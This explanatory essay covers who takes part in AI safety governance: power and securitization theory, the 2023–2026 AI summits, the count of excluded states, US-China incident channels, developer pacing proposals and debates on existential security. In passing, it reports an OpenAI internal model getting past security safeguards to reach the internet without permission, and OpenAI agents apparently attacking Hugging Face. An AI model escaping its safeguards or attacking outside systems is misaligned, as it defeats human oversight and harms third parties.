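# Who takes part in governing AI safety, and whose risks are counted

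## Power, security and who takes part in AI governance today

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Governments, companies and researchers all use the term, but they disagree about which harms are serious. Some scientists worry most about powerful systems that could one day threaten humanity. Others in AI policy regard this as speculation and a distraction from harms already happening. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, gives biased sentencing algorithms and AI-driven weapons targeting as examples of these present harms. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* defines AI safety broadly enough to include both sets of concerns, as technical, institutional and regulatory work to make AI systems reliable and secure, and to keep them from harming individuals, communities, democratic institutions and whole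 societies. This definition doesn't rank the harms, so someone still has to decide which should get funding and legislation first.

Much of the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of firms build them. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software and discuss a blood test, unlike one that only reads X-rays. AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits through which societies steer AI, including frontier systems.

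Translation also causes difficulty, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (roughly, keeping people from harm) and security (keeping adversaries out). According to the online magazine Sixth Tone, the word covers both human control over AI and issues such as content security and cybersecurity. An analyst interviewed by the China Media Project recalled that when the Communist Party spoke of *anquan* in connection with AI, it used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and control of content. Around the party's Third Plenum decision of 2024, official texts moved closer to the Western sense, which includes catastrophic risks. A Chinese and a British minister who sign the same sentence about AI safety may therefore be promising different things. English usage is also unsettled, and in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI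 Security Institute.

### Three forms of power

Deciding which harms count as serious is an exercise of power, and political scientists have long disagreed about how to tell who has power. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined contested decisions in New Haven and recorded who got their way. Power in this sense is winning a decision that others oppose. A recent example in AI policy is the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the order creates a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, and that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. By Dahl's measure, anyone who wanted frontier developers to need a licence publicly lost that decision.

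Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that Dahl could detect power only in disputes that had come up for a decision. A group also has power when it can keep an issue off the agenda by raising barriers to its public discussion, which leaves no vote and no recorded loser. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations expert advisory body, describes a possible example in AI. The body's members listed subjects that some regions treat as priorities but that the major international AI initiatives seldom take up: the governance of training data, access to computing power, capacity-building, discrimination against marginalized groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict. They attributed the gap to under-representation, but that is an inference, since a topic's absence does not prove that anyone kept it out. Governments have also discussed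 one part of military AI, autonomous weapons, for years in separate talks in Geneva.

Steven Lukes added a further form of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that there are no grievances to suppress. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two polluted, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962, and the company hardly had to lobby for the delay.

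Something similar might happen with AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts from all regions, finds that research on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. A health ministry in a country without such research might learn from these studies what to fear from AI and what to ask for, and sincerely come to want protection against problems that mainly affect other people. Lukes's idea is hard to prove, however, because showing that somebody has shaped the ministry's wishes requires showing what it would have wanted otherwise. Lukes needed Crenson's comparison between two towns for this reason, and there is no obvious equivalent comparison for AI.

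### Securitization

Calling an issue a matter of security is one of the surest ways to get it onto an agenda. Ole Wæver named this move securitization, and he set out its parts with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998). An actor, usually somebody with authority, declares that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, which is whatever the actor wants to protect, whether that is a state, a community, individuals or humanity. If an audience accepts the declaration, this makes possible an exceptional measure that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or a sudden ban.

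These terms can be applied to a one-sentence statement on AI risk that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. The actors were the signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The threat was extinction caused by AI, and the referent object was humanity. The audience was mainly governments, since the signatories wanted the danger to rank as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no exceptional measure. Buzan and his co-authors would call it a securitizing move, meaning an attempt at securitization, and would use "securitization" itself only if the audience had accepted the claim.

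Scholars who describe AI risk as securitized are making a claim about what happens when an issue is labeled a security threat. It gets more money and attention, and the people who handle it often face less scrutiny. This does not show that the risk is imaginary. *Prismatic Security*, by Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde, compares road accidents, which killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, with terrorist attacks, which killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments treat road accidents as a matter for ordinary regulation and terrorism as an emergency, but the comparison does not show that terrorism is harmless.

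This account comes from the Copenhagen School, which treats security as something people bring about by speaking. Ken Booth, Richard Wyn Jones and others of the Welsh School also argue for what security should be. They take individuals as the proper referent object and equate security with emancipation, which means freeing people from whatever stops them from living as they would choose, including their own government. Didier Bigo and others of the Paris School focus on routine rather than speeches, and study the databases and paperwork of police, border and intelligence officials.

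Each school would study a different aspect of the executive order of June 2026. A Copenhagen School scholar would examine the language the president used to justify it, and a Welsh School scholar would ask whose life it makes safer. A Paris School scholar would look first at the classified procedure for designating "covered frontier models", and would notice that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while the government's standards institute is only consulted.

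### Presence, voice, vote and capacity

People who measure participation often measure different things. These include presence (attending the discussions), voice (being listened to), vote (having a share in the decision) and capacity (being able to judge the matter without relying on someone else's account).

The summit of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, at Évian in June 2026 shows that a participant can have some of these without the others. Tanner and colleagues describe how France, the host, brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. The G7 leaders then adopted nine declarations. Kenya was present and had some voice but no vote, and formally OpenAI was in the same position. They differ in capacity, because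 a company that trains frontier models can evaluate them itself, and it also makes many of the decisions about them on its own.

Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has a vote in the General Assembly, although the Assembly's resolutions do not bind them. The AI summits hold no vote, and governments show whether they support the final text by signing it or declining to sign.

Capacity is the scarcest of the four. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even governments with their own experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, from tests that the developers largely design. A state can therefore have a vote on a frontier model but depend on its developer for information about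 it.

Including a government in AI governance does not necessarily give its people a say. Some governments answer to no electorate, and some use AI against their own citizens. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that governments had gradually opened the summits to researchers and civil society organizations, but that meaningful participation by these groups was still limited. They published this in March 2026, a month after the summit with the most signatories so far, so participation by states can be much broader than participation by the public. The UN raised both problems when it presented its advisory body's findings. In a press release that appears in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, it counted the missing states and then warned that the effects of AI might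 fall on most people "without their having any say". Including every missing state would solve the first problem but leave much of the second unsolved.

### Who builds frontier AI

The United States and China develop most of the world's notable AI models. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 in 2025 and institutions in China 35, while the rest of the world produced 13. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. "Notable" models include some that are not at the frontier, and the cluster figures omit clusters that their owners keep secret, but neither limitation is large enough to change the ranking.

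In these countries, the main AI developers are companies. The private sector produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the panel, many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities therefore "sit inside private firms". Outsiders also see little of the research. Companies do most of the leading work, but their researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

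A few other places have something like a veto because the supply chain depends on them. Single suppliers have 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia for making those chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. The Global South, which some writers call the Global Majority, covers the states of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, which mostly import frontier AI. UNCTAD points out that many of these countries supply rare-earth metals and the labour of content moderators but have little say in AI governance.

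### The AI summits from 2023 to 2026

The British government opened the series of AI summits in 2023 with a small meeting on the risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Three more summits followed, which MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* lists in order.

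| Summit | Host | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU (ministerial statement) | signed | did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | about 60 countries and organizations | did not sign | signed |
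| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 88 countries and organizations, soon 91 | signed | signed |

The last row needs some explanation. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organizations backed the nonbinding text. India's technology minister split the total into 86 countries and two organizations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the number of countries to 89, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

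The number of signatories roughly tripled in a little over two years. However, signing a non-binding text commits a signatory to little, and the list of names does not show who drafted the text. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries took part in New Delhi, but still raises the question of what the declaration means for governance led by the Global South.

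Attendance figures are even weaker evidence of who takes part in governance. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) lists 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi. Another Brookings article, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, gives 300,000 for New Delhi. Even the lower figure describes a crowd that included thousands of young engineers, rather than a group of negotiators.

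### The count of 118 states

The most quoted figure on exclusion from AI governance is that 118 of the 193 UN member states take no part in it. It comes from the United Nations advisory body's report of September 2024, and what its members counted is narrower than the usual wording. They took seven international initiatives:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies (2019)
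- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

They then counted how many of the seven each state had itself endorsed. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough.

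Seven states were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 21 were party to exactly one, and 118 to none. Grouped by UN region, those 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

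Some of this follows from the choice of initiatives. The seven states with a full score are the G7 members, and no other country could have reached seven because the sample includes a G7 statement. The count also leaves out UN instruments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and the UN is where the 118 do have a vote. The advisory body excluded these because it wanted to know how far initiatives outside the UN reach, and its members conceded that some selectivity is understandable while governments are still experimenting. The regional pattern is much harder to explain by the choice of initiatives, because only two of the seven texts came from the G7 and the G20, and African states are nearly as absent from the other five.

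Some later reports have used the figure to make broader claims than the evidence supports. UNCTAD repeated it in 2025, crediting the advisory body. The United Nations panel took it from UNCTAD in 2026 and wrote of 118 countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice". The count shows only that countries had endorsed none of seven texts by mid-2024, which does not by itself mean they have no voice.

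The list of 118 countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives is also out of date. In 2024, 75 states were party to at least one, but 89 countries have now signed the New Delhi declaration. If all 89 are UN members, at least 14 of them must come from the list of 118, and probably more, because some of the 75 may not have signed. Other forums have opened too. In July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, the UN convened all 193 member states for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

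## The case for agreement among the leading powers and developers first

Supporters of small-group governance want the few states and firms that control frontier AI to agree on the first rules, with other governments joining later. They can accept that most of the world has little say at present. They argue that a small negotiation is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, and that people in the excluded countries would gain more from preventing one than from their governments taking part in the talks.

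### Why a few parties might be enough

The argument starts from who could cause an accident. A country that trains no frontier models cannot lose control of one during training, so its promise to be careful adds little. The United States and China dominate both model-building and computing power, so an agreement binding both governments and their leading companies would cover most places where a frontier accident could begin. In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, argued more generally for bringing together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem.

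The group has to be complete as well as small. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The island floods if the sea rises above the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Frontier AI may be similar, since one careless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful. On this view, the talks need to include every actor who can build a frontier system, and nobody else.

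Fewer parties should also agree faster. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given text, two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, twenty will all accept it about 36% of the time, and all 193 UN members will accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real governments influence each other and many treaties do not need unanimity. In practice, diplomats often secure a broad agreement by weakening the text until nobody objects.

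To check that a developer has respected a limit, inspectors might need access to its computing clusters, its training code and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Test results can be dangerous too, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network is partly a set of instructions. Supporters conclude that only a few parties can safely see enough to verify an agreement.

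This is the weakest step, because the leading powers and developers are also rivals and have the most to gain from each other's secrets. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

Finally, an agreement that prevents a global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, also protects people whose governments never signed it. This argument is much weaker for harms that fall on particular groups, such as biased credit scoring, because citizens of the negotiating countries could be safe from them while other people are not.

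### The nuclear precedents

The Cold War offers the closest historical test. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum creating a direct teletype link. They used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets in the Mediterranean. A misunderstanding there could have harmed many countries that had no access to the link.

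Less than seven weeks after the memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their negotiators finished the text in under two weeks, after years of wider talks on a complete ban had stalled. They then opened it to other states, and about a hundred signed within months. Radioactive fallout declined around the world, including in countries that had not joined.

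The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is probably the best precedent for small-group governance, but it worked under conditions that AI may not meet. France and China, which were building their own arsenals, did not sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Verification was also unusually easy, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. They left underground tests legal, partly because they could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement may be harder to verify, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what model it is training.

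The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the clearest case of superpowers drafting a text and then opening it to everyone. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons won several changes, including Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states joined. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although the treaty is only one of the reasons the number has stayed below his estimate.

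The treaty also disadvantaged the states that did not write it. It recognises five nuclear powers, and Article VI sets no deadline for their disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built a bomb. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out and built bombs, and Pakistan has recently warned about gatekeeping in AI. The states that won changes in Geneva could bargain because the superpowers needed their promise not to build nuclear weapons. A country with no prospect of training a frontier model has much less to offer in exchange for changes to an AI treaty.

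Later arms control gives some support to the argument from secrecy. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Rivals can therefore give each other access that they would not give the whole world, though these two took 24 years after setting up the hotline to do so.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The closest AI equivalent to the hotline is an agreement that the United States and China announced in September 2026. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng first held about eight hours of talks in New York, which covered a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and the governments announced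 a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. President Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for any AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. But the Chinese government's statement, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A commentator in The Jakarta Post suspects that the loose American term lets both sides discuss extreme dangers without committing to technical definitions. The Chinese statement contains no definitions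 either, though it uses the ordinary term "AI".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover rapid warnings about serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before deployment, and human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In mid-November, seven or eight weeks after the announcement, the channel was not yet operational. Sources told Reuters that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The 1963 line took ten weeks to start working, so the delay alone does not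 show bad faith.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

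The military understanding has a precedent in Xi and President Biden's November 2024 agreement that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The version Bessent described is much broader and therefore much harder to interpret. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance.

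Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen show how a government can favour a small group on principle, rejecting global rules while leaving room for rules made by two countries. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

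The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Cold War governments also built weapons while they negotiated limits on them. But if each side believes that its safety depends on being ahead, the two can agree to exchange warnings and still find it very hard to agree on a limit to AI capability.

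*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, with He and Bessent leading the two sides. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Agreements among the developers

Small-group governance also includes the companies, which control much of what a government would want to regulate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The auditor could provide some outside scrutiny, depending on how much access each company gives it and whether it can publish its findings. No law requires a company to stay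 in the accord.

Some developers have asked for more than this. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Pacing" here means slowing the arrival of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. AI company employees have signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

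The case for coordination is that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, so each might be willing to slow down only if the others do too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has asked for common standards so that cautious firms do not fall behind. Frontier firms are few enough that each could plausibly monitor the others.

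Amodei put figures on his proposal in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. This is a first attempt to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. As Reece (2026) puts it in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast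 AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders with how much smarter than people it should become.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous capability. The 14-day waiting periods would then total only 84 days. Amodei regards 14 days as a small first step and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days between models.

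Amodei also doubts that agreements among companies are enough. UA.News quotes him as saying the only way to ensure widespread compliance "is to enshrine it in law". He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and independent experts inside each company with the same access as employees. The second proposal weakens the argument from secrecy. If an outside expert can inspect a frontier laboratory under a duty of confidentiality, other governments could help to choose the expert without seeing the weights.

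Proposals from American companies do not bind Chinese ones, and prominent Chinese experts have rejected the idea of slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said regulators should focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the pace of development should depend on evidence and the market, not on appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report. The experts spoke only for themselves, but their views suggest that the two countries are closer to agreement on reporting accidents than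 on how fast to develop AI.

### Pax Silica

The United States has built another small group, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. It began in December 2025, when American officials signed a founding declaration with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration. Its ten signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that they promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that AI depends on.

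These issues concern security more than safety, and the declaration's framework does not focus on testing models. The group could still matter for safety one day, because developers need advanced chips to train frontier models, and its members supply some of the machines, materials and memory needed for those chips. In principle, they could refuse to supply anyone who ignored a safety rule.

But the group is incomplete because it leaves out China. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China also has leverage. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

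According to the editorial, Pax Silica now has 26 signatories and its founding text is not binding. Some members are also working with China. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Kazakhstan also belongs to China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. These overlaps may help anyone who later seeks a wider agreement.

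### Whether an incident channel is a first step

The main objection to the US-China channel is that it sets no standard and allows no outside verification. The Tribune compares a hotline without a threshold to a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up. Neither government has said which incidents would require a call or what it would have to disclose. Other countries will not hear the calls, and some want much more than a hotline. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and a UN body that could verify compliance. The Tribune also warns that talks about stability between two powers could become an attempt to set rules for everyone else.

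Defenders reply that the channel is only a beginning. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security risks, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the US and China need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who have never spoken to each other will find it hard to judge whether a warning from the other side is honest. Even The Jakarta Post, which finds no shared standards or binding restraints in the agreement, calls the agreement's measures "prudent first steps".

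The nuclear record partly supports this reply. The 1963 memorandum also set no threshold, and said only that the link was for use in an emergency. In 1971 the two governments signed a separate agreement to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A definition did follow the link, but only after eight years. After a similar wait, a definition would probably come too late to be of much use in an industry where a chief executive describes six weeks as a very substantial delay.

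The Tribune is also right that both superpowers knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, whereas an AI incident can go unrecognised even by the company responsible. OpenAI said it took about a week in July 2026 to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government cannot promptly warn others about something its own companies have not noticed, so a useful channel also depends on monitoring inside the laboratories.

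The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's proposal in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) would address part of this. He suggests that Washington and Beijing should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to discuss how to assess models before deployment could include this. A shared list of required tests would be a standard as well as a line of communication, and if the two governments published it, a ministry in Jakarta could ask any developer selling in Indonesia for the results.

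## The case from critical security studies: asking who is being protected

Supporters of small-group governance say that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would protect everyone. Scholars in critical security studies examine such claims by asking who defines the threat, whose security is at stake and who benefits. A government can aim to protect its citizens, its allies, its companies or all of humanity, and a measure that protects one of these may do little for the others. Scholars in the field can accept that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether naming humanity as the referent object, or the thing to be protected, makes people safer or mainly gives powerful states a better-sounding reason for what they already want to do.

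### Sears and the survival of humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wanted governments to organise security around the survival of humanity. In 2020 he proposed a framework called existential security, for threats that people have created and that could end civilization or the human species. He thought national security, which protects the state, suited these threats badly and could even make them worse. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, collects the abstracts of his work.

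In his dissertation, Sears asked why states keep failing to deal with such threats. He built on macrosecuritization, Buzan and Wæver's term for securitization at a scale above the state, for instance in the name of humanity. Since no world authority can speak or act for humanity, Sears argued, the outcome depends on how the great powers see the danger. They can see a technology as a threat to everybody, which means states have to restrain themselves together, or they can see a rival as a threat to the nation, which means the nation should get the technology first. When the second view prevails, Sears wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". He thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups behind each view were, and what political leaders believed.

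One of his cases was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. But the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. Neither government was willing to be the weaker one in the meantime. Although Baruch had spoken for humanity, the two governments bargained as rivals, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

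Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is harder to fit to the theory. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want a cheaper means of mass killing to spread to its enemies. Concern for national security therefore helped produce a ban that protects everyone. The ban was also less successful than it looked, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme.

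It is hard to tell from cases like these whether the national story causes the failure. Intense rivalry could make leaders talk about national survival and also make them unwilling to cooperate, in which case speaking about humanity instead would achieve little. Sears's own emphasis on the balance of power is compatible with this explanation. His definition makes the cause harder to identify, because he counted a macrosecuritization as failed if states did not do enough to reduce the danger.

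### Futerman's reply to Aschenbrenner

The dissertation's third case was AI. Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, took the argument further in a 2024 essay. He criticized *Situational Awareness*, published that June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence within about a decade and thought the United States had to build it before China did, through a government project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

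Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and six of "humanity". The word "existential" appeared seven times, but only one use clearly referred to a danger AI poses to humanity, and three described an "existential race" with China. Word counts are weak evidence, since a writer can care about humanity without using the word, but these suggest that Aschenbrenner expected threats to national security to move his readers more than threats to humanity.

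Aschenbrenner presented the race as a forecast. Futerman objected that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts if officials believe it. Once officials think that national survival depends on being first, they see slowing down as losing, and a moratorium or a joint international project becomes very hard to suggest. Decision-making also becomes more secretive, which leaves safety researchers with less influence. Many of the atomic scientists who wanted international control lost their influence in this way after 1945. The race could also lead to war. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and a nuclear power that agreed might attack before its rival finished building it.

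Aschenbrenner has a serious answer, which is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. With a lead of a year or two, rather than two months, a country can take an extra six months to make a dangerous system safe. He also wants to protect the free world as a whole, and thinks an authoritarian government with superintelligence would be a disaster for people far beyond America.

This only works if the leading country notices its lead and is willing to use it up. Futerman pointed out that governments have been bad at both. In the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead, and work on the atomic bomb continued after the Allies learned that Germany was not close to having one. The historical record seems to support Futerman on this point.

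Futerman had more trouble showing that the alternative, an appeal to humanity, is available. His best example of a successful one is the agreement to protect the ozone layer, but the chemical industry could develop substitutes for the gases that governments were banning, and nobody has a substitute for frontier AI. Some readers replied that national security officials might be the only people able to get any safety measures adopted in Washington. Futerman noted that many such measures, including technical standards and tests of dangerous capabilities, don't require anyone to declare an emergency.

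### Three doubts about securing humanity

Futerman and Sears both assume that it is better to protect humanity than the nation. Hobson and Corry (2023) question this assumption in *Existential security*, a short article named after Sears's framework. They welcome his attempt to define security in the study of existential risk, a field that had mostly taken the term for granted. But they see the framework as itself a securitizing move, and they doubt three parts of it.

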